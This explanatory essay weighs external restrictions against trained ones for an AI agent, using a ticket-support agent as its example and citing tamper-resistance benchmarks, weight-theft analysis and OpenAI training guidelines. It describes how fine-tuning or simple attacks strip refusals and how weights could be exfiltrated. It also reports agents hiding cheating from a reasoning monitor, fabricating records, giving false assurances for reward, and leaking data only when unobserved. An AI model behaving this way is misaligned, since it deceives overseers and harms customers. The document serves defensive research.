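| Habit of asking before deleting | As tested | Customer's data can weaken it | Whoever holds the copy can remove it |
| Filters on the provider's servers | In force | In force | Absent |
| Approval gate in the developer's software | In force | In force if the customer uses that software | Absent |
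| Restricted login on the company's database | In force | In force | In force, but only for that database |

The approval gate and the restricted login are both external restrictions, but only the login still matters after a theft. The gate sits between the model and its tools, so a thief who runs the copy with different software bypasses it. The database still enforces its privileges when the thief connects to it.

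The copy normally has no password for that database. However, a thief who broke into the company's network may have taken a credential along with the weights, so the company should replace its credentials after any theft. A model can also memorise passwords in its training text, so the developer should remove any passwords from old tickets before using the tickets for training.

Developers can publish filters alongside a model's weights, but users can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about rules on who may use a model.

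Publication is also irreversible. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because it hosted the model. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A learned restriction in a published model therefore has to withstand whatever anyone tries later, because the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

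### How easily tampering removes refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm an attacker with full access can get out of a model. It tested 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack. Of the nine kinds of tampering it used, six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one altered its internal activity while it ran.

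For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 settings, for a total of 7,560 runs. The researchers kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45%, for instance, could not drop below 40.5%. Without this limit, the search could pick models that had stopped refusing but had also become useless. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimized only for harmfulness.

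The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader that scores each response from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. An average of 0.74 could therefore mean that the model answered 74% of the requests perfectly and refused the rest, or that it answered all of them somewhat vaguely.

The worst attack on each of the 21 models produced a score above 0.74. For the models of 7 to 8 billion weights without special defences, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Taking the highest of 360 results for each model slightly overstates the harm, because some of those results will have been high by chance. But the average score across the malicious attacks was also high, at 0.82 to 0.85 for the same group of 7 to 8 billion weight models.

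Some form of *jailbreak-tuning*, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), produced the highest harmfulness score on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, but much less. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmless runs averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious ones.

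A high score after tampering partly reflects how competent the model is. After attacks, the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 scored higher than the base versions because they wrote better answers, though both refused at similar rates. In the Qwen3 family, the instruction-trained versions scored lower because they refused more often and answered harmful requests less well. The researchers found no general rule about whether ordinary safety training makes a model harder to tamper with.

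Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the scores of the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. *TamperBench* measures refusals in conversation, not how an agent uses its tools, so it doesn't show directly how quickly a thief could make the ticket agent delete without asking. But the agent's habit of asking first is also a tendency that training added to a model that knows how to delete, and nothing in these results suggests that it would be harder to remove.

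### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can try to prepare a learned restriction for tampering by attacking the model during training. The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed mainly to keep a model from recovering knowledge relevant to weapons. It works in these steps:

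1. The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, this was an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text.
2. The training program copies the current weights and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning, using an attack drawn at random from a prepared set.
3. It measures how well the safeguard has held in the attacked copy, and computes how the copy's weights would have to change for it to hold better.
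4. It applies that change to the original weights, together with a second change that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, in these experiments 750 times.

If θ stands for the weights, the program looks for the θ that minimises

w × average over attacks of L(attack(θ)) + K(θ)

L is large when the attacked copy has regained the hazardous knowledge. K is large when the unattacked model has got worse at ordinary text or when its internal activity on that text has drifted from its starting point. The weight w, which was 3 or 4 in these experiments, sets the balance between L and K.

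Step 4 is an approximation. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it assumes that a change that would help the attacked copy would also help the original. An exact calculation would have to trace how each small change in the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack.

The choice of L matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose L to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being maximally uncertain about the next word of a hazardous text. With this version, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

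To test the result, they ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing gives 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | General knowledge, no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
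| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, attacks restored most of what RMU had hidden but little of what TAR had hidden. TAR also reduced general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the three subjects. Some attacks that differed from those in the training set, such as by using unusual learning rates, were more effective against TAR.

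TAR helped much less when the researchers used it to protect refusals, which are closer to a restriction on action. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Why claims of thousands of steps shrank

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims hundreds. Between the two versions, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original tests on the published models and found that small changes produced very different results.

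One change was to rerun the same attack with a different random seed, which alters details such as the order of the training examples. They did this five times per attack, for TAR and for another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the learning rates those developers had tested, the worst of the five new runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. Repeated runs also broke TAR, as did small changes to the training software, the attack settings and the format of the test questions.

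Average results are a poor guide because an attacker can make many attempts and keep the best one. If a single run has a 20% chance of breaking a safeguard, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 67% in five independent runs and 99% in twenty. A developer who runs each attack once and sees it fail has therefore learned little about whether it would succeed in twenty attempts.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, and compare such claims to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and does not cover other tools or longer attempts. A claim that a model withstands "fine-tuning" is much broader than the tests behind it.

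Casper and colleagues reviewed the wider research on defences against harmful fine-tuning. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples. When other groups test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

*TamperBench* reports similar results. The published TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama's, but its MMLU-Pro score had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Only eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, which is worse than guessing, and the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness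 after attack. Most of the other defences barely changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks.

A defence against fine-tuning may also be irrelevant if the attacker doesn't need to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that makes a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. They used two simple, well-known attacks that involve no further training and so never trigger this loss. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers before and after the stronger attack.

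| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

TAR did considerably better than SEAM, although it already answered 29% of HarmBench requests before the attack. The researchers counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded, which favours the attacker. Trying just ten variants, chosen in advance, still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. Adding this kind of attack to the defence's training lowered the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

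Kuo and colleagues conclude that these defences suppress the harmful knowledge without removing it, so an attacker can bring it back without any fine-tuning.

Slowing an attacker's training is also of limited use when training is cheap. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make this harder. A developer who wants to know what a thief could do with a model should therefore test its dangerous abilities after removing its refusals. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

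### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker cannot bring back knowledge the model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

The researchers filtered the text in two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a keyword list and let through about 91% of them without further checks. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were actually about the hazardous subject. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keyword search, about 8% of the total.

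The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on questions about biological threats, with no visible loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still knew less than the ordinary one. The researchers estimated that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous subjects.

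Even 10,000 training steps take little computing power. The attacks ran for about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data would be harder to get. The hazardous text and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and cover only a fairly harmless substitute for the real subject. Nobody has measured how much good data an attacker would need.

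The evidence is also limited because the models were small, had no instruction training and answered mostly multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed many questions whose answers models could guess. Larger attempts at filtering have had mixed results, and Casper and colleagues report that one form was ineffective in gpt-oss.

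#### Information supplied in context

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. An agent with a search tool may therefore be able to find the missing knowledge with a single query.

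Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the summaries. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries, as someone with the weights can do. Searching well may still take some expertise, as it does for people, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested whether a large model that knows nothing about a subject is worse at researching it.

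#### Habits are not knowledge

Filtering training data also seems to do little to strengthen restrictions on what a model is willing to do. Two other groups trained models on text without toxic or other harmful material and then gave them safety training. These models sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently help them withstand fine-tuning.

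They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no particular facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anything. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the ticket agent. The agent's rule concerns a habit, and the forbidden action relies on knowing how to delete a database record. This is ordinary programming knowledge that appears in countless documents, and the agent needs it for approved deletions.

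#### What ignorance costs an agent

An AI agent that orders materials and plans experiments for a laboratory may not recognise that an ordinary-looking order is part of something dangerous if its training left out everything about dangerous pathogens. The groups that filtered out harmful text explained their results in a similar way, suggesting that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this applies to scientific facts, but they measured what their models knew and did not test how well an agent built on them would recognise danger.

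How much useful knowledge filtering removes also depends on how closely that knowledge is related to the harmful knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe computer security as an unresolved case, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A broad filter also removes harmless material, and a developer who discovers too late that it removed too much may have to retrain the model from the start.

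O'Brien and colleagues propose a partial remedy for hosted models. The provider could keep the hazardous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users, which would make part of the restriction external. The laboratory's agent could look up whether an order is dangerous, but a thief who took only the weights would have to find that information elsewhere.

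### Fine-tuning services

A provider that fine-tunes a model for its customers can intervene at more points than a developer who has lost the weights. It can inspect the training data, add safety examples to it, limit how much the weights change, repair the model afterwards and test it before anyone uses it. It can also close a customer's account.

Filters on the training data have a poor record. The attack that disabled many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails with ten examples went through OpenAI's own service. Providers have since added checks on customers' data, but Hossain and colleagues cite several later studies in which researchers got harmful data past such checks by disguising it or mixing a little of it into harmless data. Davies and colleagues (2025), one of the groups they cite, describe a fundamental limit on defences that judge each item separately, because a set of examples can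 teach something that no single example reveals. Casper and colleagues still list reliably detecting disguised data as an open problem.

Even an imperfect filter limits how much harmful data an attacker can use, which can make other defences more effective. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the data were harmful. With settings tuned against this attack, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82 on any model. The tuned defences might therefore be useful in a service that checks its customers' data, but they would be nearly useless for published weights.

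The most likely threat to the ticket agent's rule is a customer with no bad intentions. Suppose the customer sends the provider 5,000 old tickets, and in some of them staff deleted a duplicate account without asking anyone. These examples contain nothing that a filter for weapons, abuse or fraud is meant to catch. The fine-tuned agent learns to delete accounts without asking, and the provider's output filters will probably allow the command too, because deleting one record is a normal database operation.

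The provider can't know that this customer forbids unapproved deletions. The customer therefore has to search its tickets for such deletions before sending the tickets to the provider, test the fine-tuned model itself, and deny the agent's login permission to delete. Only the last of these measures still works if the customer overlooks some of the tickets.

A provider with 1,000 customers would need three million trials to test every customer's model for the provider's rules, at 3,000 trials each, and would have to repeat a customer's trials whenever that customer trains again. The filters around the model take less work because one set covers all the customers, however different their weights have become.

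### Keeping the weights from being copied

A determined thief can remove most of a learned restriction, so the developer's best protection is to prevent the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights, including attacks on software, bribery of employees and physical break-ins. It defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Among other measures, it recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them.

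The size of the weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. A model like Reflection's Beam, with 501 billion weights, takes up about one terabyte if each weight uses two bytes. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which leaves time to notice it. The limit doesn't have to slow down the agent's replies, because text needs very little bandwidth. But it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a compressed copy would take less time to transfer.

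Continued training makes the weights harder to guard because it produces more copies. An online system that saves a checkpoint every five hours creates 144 in 30 days. The developer needs to keep some of them for rollback and for comparison with a frozen model. But a thief needs only one, and may prefer a copy from before the safety training, which has no restrictions to remove. The developer should therefore protect old and unfinished checkpoints as strictly as the current model, and delete those it no longer needs.

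Researchers are also looking for external restrictions that would stay with a copy. Casper and colleagues discuss three, mainly as ways to release a model in stages:

- *Hardware locking* ties a model to particular secure chips, so that a copy won't run elsewhere. It requires specialised hardware, and it is unclear whether it would be practical.
- *Split deployment* keeps some of the model's layers on the developer's server. The user's machine and the server then have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if they are small.
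- *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer run an encrypted model without decrypting it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than Beam has.

Other methods mark a model's weights or compare them with known models. These can help a developer recognise a stolen copy, but they don't limit what the copy can do.

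## Deciding where to put each limit

Limits on an agent's database permissions still hold after any change to its weights, but they cannot stop it from writing something false to a customer. Training can restrict actions that no program detects, though further training can erode those restrictions. The developer therefore has to decide where to put the limit for each rule separately.

### A procedure in five steps

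1. **State the forbidden action as an outcome, and name who may permit it.** "Never run DELETE" leaves out overwriting. "No customer record may be lost unless a person has approved the loss of that record" covers both and tells a programmer what to check.
2. **Ask whether software can recognise the action at a point the developer controls**, such as the database or the approval gate. An exact check is worth much more than a judge model that makes mistakes.
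3. **Ask who may later change the weights or hold a copy.** An external restriction on the developer's own systems does nothing about a copy used elsewhere.
4. **Estimate the reward for a violation.** This is D, the reward advantage of the forbidden action, in the cases where the rule and the score conflict. Customers' ratings count if the agent learns from them.
5. **Assign the limit.** If an exact check exists, enforce the limit outside the weights and train the agent to comply as a second layer. If only judgement can recognise a violation, put the limit in the weights, reduce D, and use external restrictions to contain the damage. If the rule must hold in a stolen copy, count only on what the weights contain or lack.

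The answer to the second question depends partly on how the developer builds the agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes giving the model a finite list of action types. The model fills in a structured proposal, a program with no language model allows or denies it, and trusted code carries it out if it is allowed. A program can check such proposals exactly, but it can't exactly check the commands of an agent that is free to write any command.

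Applied to three of the ticket agent's rules, the procedure gives three different answers.

| Rule | Can software recognise a violation? | What a violation earns | Where the limit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion without approval | Yes, at the database | A closed ticket when nobody answers the request | Outside, with training as a second layer |
| No misleading customers | Only for some facts | A closed ticket when the truth would leave it open | In the weights, with external checks on those facts |
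| No help with malware | Partly, on the provider's servers | Almost nothing | Both, with separate protection for the weights |

### No deletion without approval

The database can enforce this rule exactly. The agent submits the record's number and a reason, and the separate deletion service acts only if its own log shows that a person approved deleting that record. Further training does not change this check, and a stolen copy of the model has no login. A learned restriction would be under constant pressure because D is 1 whenever nobody answers a request in time, so the company should not depend on one.

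Training the agent to ask first is still useful, because the agent then wastes less time on commands that fail. The training also provides some protection if an administrator grants the wrong privilege.

This external restriction still depends partly on the agent's honesty. If the agent describes a paying customer's account as an empty duplicate, the approver may validly approve a harmful deletion. The service should therefore read the last payment date and any unpaid invoices directly from the database and show them next to the agent's explanation.

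### No misleading customers

Software can check only part of this rule. If the agent writes that a refund has gone out, a program can compare the claim with the payment records. Better still, the program can insert the refund's status itself, so the agent never writes that sentence. But no program can list every way of giving a false impression. For example, "Our engineers know about the fault" is misleading, even if true, when nobody plans to fix it.

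*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with people. An employer can take away an employee's access to a file, but not her ability to tell others what she knows. Likewise, an agent that answers customers has to be able to write sentences, so it can also write false ones.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether a model hides or misrepresents obstacles that keep it from finishing a task. OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change tasks and environments to find ways to make a model misbehave. These agents found models that had fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A support agent could similarly invent a customer's lost settings and claim to have restored them.

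The reward can favour this behaviour. Suppose the agent can't solve 5% of tickets. If an honest report scores 0 and a false assurance closes the ticket and scores 1, D is 1 on those tickets. Online learning could strengthen this incentive, because a customer may rate a reassuring answer highly before discovering that it is false.

Baum and colleagues recommend reducing *goal pressure*, their term for how strongly training rewards task success. The company could do this by giving a reward of 0.8 for an honest report and a proper handover to staff, which would reduce D to 0.2. If a judge model detects one false assurance in five, the break-even penalty would then fall from 5 to 1, provided the training program doesn't normalise the rewards. The company should give the 0.8 only when staff confirm that the agent could not have solved the ticket. Otherwise, the agent could get more reward by handing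 over hard tickets than by trying to solve them.

This limit has to be in the weights, so the company must test it before every release. Staff should also read a random sample of conversations. If the agent misleads a customer in one conversation in 1,000 and staff read 200 a week, they will find a case about once every five weeks. That is too slow to protect individual customers, so the company also needs to limit the harm a false statement can do, for example by making it easy to reopen a ticket.

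### No help with malware

The provider can put classifiers around the model on its own servers. If the ticket company's customers never need program code, the company can add a cruder check that rejects any reply containing it. Writing malware doesn't help resolve support tickets, so D is close to zero and the direct route of erosion hardly matters. Training on harmless tickets could still weaken the model's refusals by the indirect route.

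A stolen copy comes without either check, and inexpensive fine-tuning can remove its refusals. Siddiqui and colleagues consider controlling the training data the most robust defence for open weights, but they note that a model may be able to combine harmless facts to reconstruct what the developer removed. This is a particular problem for malware, which relies on ordinary programming knowledge.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that removing such knowledge isn't futile, because making it harder to recover still stops most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. The ticket company can create the same obstacle more easily by choosing a model with modest programming skills, since answering support tickets doesn't require an expert programmer.

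How much a theft matters also depends on what is already public. If the company built its agent from published weights, a thief who wanted to write malware could download those weights instead, and the stolen copy would add little. Preventing theft matters much more if the model is a far better programmer than any public one.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose the agent proposes an unapproved deletion in one of every 1,000 decisions, and the external restriction lets through one of every 1,000 such proposals. If the two failures are independent, the agent deletes a record without approval in one of every million decisions.

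Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers at once. With q as the failure rate of each layer and s as the shared fraction, the rate at which both fail is

sq + ((1 − s)q)²

For q = 0.001 and s = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so the joint failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent failures. Strengthening one layer hardly helps in this case. Making the external restriction's separate failures ten times rarer lowers the joint rate by less than 1%, whereas halving the shared failures nearly halves it. Even if only one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the joint rate is twice what it would be if failures were independent.

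Combining alignment techniques adds no protection if they all fail under exactly the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for seven techniques and seven ways they can fail.

A single training change can create such an overlap. OpenAI notes that persistence helps its long-running models solve difficult problems but also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. Suppose that in nine of ten checkpoints, each layer fails once in 1,000 times. The tenth checkpoint follows a run that rewarded persistence, and there the agent proposes a deletion once in 100 decisions and gets round the external restriction once in 100 attempts. Each layer then fails an average of 1.9 times in 1,000 across the ten checkpoints, so a developer who assumed the layers failed independently would expect 3.6 joint failures in a million decisions. The true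 average is 10.9, and almost all of these failures come from the tenth checkpoint.

The layers can also share a mistaken definition. If the training examples and the approval gate both define deletion as the DELETE command, neither covers overwriting. The layers can also share an input, and Bhattarai and Vu point out that text which deceives an agent may also deceive a learned filter reading it. A database privilege avoids this problem because the database does not interpret the text.

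Training can also make a monitor ineffective. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained an agent against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The agent kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. A defending model that comes from the same training as the agent may share its blind spots.

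The developer can measure part of the overlap. Testers can fine-tune a copy of each new checkpoint until it attempts deletions freely, put it behind the usual restrictions in a disposable system, and count the deletions that succeed. This tests the external restriction against an agent that has the new checkpoint's skills but not its trained restriction. The test won't reveal a mistaken definition if the testers use the same one.

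Failure rates also don't show how much damage one failure can do. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 forbidden deletions a year, each of one record. A classifier that misses one in 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of letting at least one through. If the database privileges instead have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a gap that lets every deletion through, there is a 99.9% chance of losing nothing and a 0.1% chance of losing all 1,000 records. The average loss is the same, but a company that relies on the privileges has more need of backups that the agent can't delete.

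### The dispute over priority

Researchers disagree about which layer to rely on most. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that *capability control*, which sets hard limits on what a system may do, should be a separate goal from *alignment*, which aims to make a model follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit applies in every context, so on this view it forbids detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, whoever asks.

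They recommend combining limits on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each has a different weakness. For agents with sensitive tools, they call system controls a primary line of defence.

They trace an opposing view to Askell and colleagues (2021), that a fully aligned model would need no separate limits. They reply that context can mislead even a well-trained model, so a hard limit is still necessary as a backstop. They also suspect that hard limits cause most of the performance loss attributed to alignment, and cite needless refusals as evidence. This is a conjecture, because current training mixes alignment with hard limits.

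The ticket agent's rules don't all fit this division. The deletion rule depends on context, because approval makes an otherwise forbidden deletion acceptable, but software can still enforce it by looking up the approval. A rule with exceptions can be enforced from outside as long as a program can check whether an exception applies.

#### Enforcement outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can never guarantee that an agent will ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The model receives genuine instructions and untrusted text in the same stream, and an attacker can imitate anything in the text that marks an instruction as genuine. They don't claim that every deployment will fail, but where a failure would be serious, they want a program outside the model to decide what the agent may do.

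Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining rewards. They argue that a reward can represent a rule only as a penalty for breaking it. A person who keeps a confidence doesn't weigh it against what they could gain by breaking it, but for an agent trained by reward, a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Training also penalizes only the violations that are detected.

Their example is an email agent that could close a stalled deal by forwarding a private message. One policy never forwards private messages, and another forwards them only when nobody would notice. The two earn the same reward wherever the training program detects violations. Where it misses them, the second policy closes more deals and earns more reward, so training favours it. Ordinary tests can't tell the two apart, because the agent is observed during a test and the second policy forwards private messages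 only when nobody would notice.

This argument is about which policy the reward favours, and Baum and colleagues do not claim that every training run produces an agent of the second kind. They also say the argument about penalties does not apply to supervised fine-tuning, which imposes none for violations. In Plaut's experiments, agents kept most of their safety gain after later training for helpfulness, so a learned restriction can last for a while, though this is not guaranteed.

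An OpenAI study provides some evidence on whether models behave better when tested. It covered models that often engage in *metagaming*, which means recognising a test and adjusting to it. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved well only in tests. But OpenAI could count those warnings only because it was monitoring real use, so the study doesn't show how the models behave when unobserved.

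*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) makes a practical case for external enforcement. It sorts 52 incidents between March 2016 and January 2026 by the part of the surrounding software that could have prevented or reduced the harm. These judgements benefit from hindsight, because it is much easier to name a check that would have stopped an incident once you know how it happened. The survey also doesn't show that better training wouldn't have prevented the same incidents.

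#### The case for trained judgement

The main argument for relying on trained judgement is that nobody can write a rule for every harmful act in advance. Supporters of external enforcement concede part of this. Baum and colleagues apply their remedy only to rules whose violations someone can specify beforehand. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish unauthorised actions from harm in general, and note that a user who is allowed to send emails can still send harmful ones.

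In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts external control as one layer of defence. But if a model tends to get round its restrictions to finish a task, he rejects monitoring it and catching its attempts as a medium- or long-term solution, because those attempts keep getting better. He warns that patching each symptom leaves developers "sitting on a time bomb", and wants them to use incidents to find the underlying problem.

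This is a good reason to keep working on trained restrictions even when the external ones hold. But trained judgement may not survive the next training run, even for rules that depend on it, such as not misleading customers.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) suggests that a system can learn what a rule covers from people's corrections, as long as it records the result in a form people can inspect and a separate layer enforces it. The paper compares this to companies, which employ independent compliance departments instead of trying to reform every employee's character. For example, staff might notice that the ticket agent has replaced both the name and the email address on an account, which makes the original customer impossible to find. They could add this case to the gate's definition of deletion, and the gate would apply the new definition to every later checkpoint, but someone still has to notice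 the first case.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that combine these approaches, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They call for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term aim. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines call alignment training the first line of defence and add containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

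Much of the advice on alignment training is about not rewarding bad behaviour. Agents and human reviewers should look for training tasks that a model can complete by cheating, and graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should track how often models recognise tests. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitor. This removes one reason the learned restriction and the monitor might fail together.

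OpenAI recommends testing containment by attacking the sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier training runs, so that the tests keep up with the models' abilities. It also wants developers to store tamper-proof records of what agents did. Monitoring should catch as many misaligned actions as possible and alert a person on call.

Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A second team member has to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The dissenting report may expose assumptions that several layers depend on, although a colleague from the same company may make the same assumptions.

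In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) clarified how much the company relies on each layer. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As models gain broader access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so "first line of defence" seems to describe the order in which the layers act. The company also does not want to rely on sandboxing alone, citing the Hugging Face incident.
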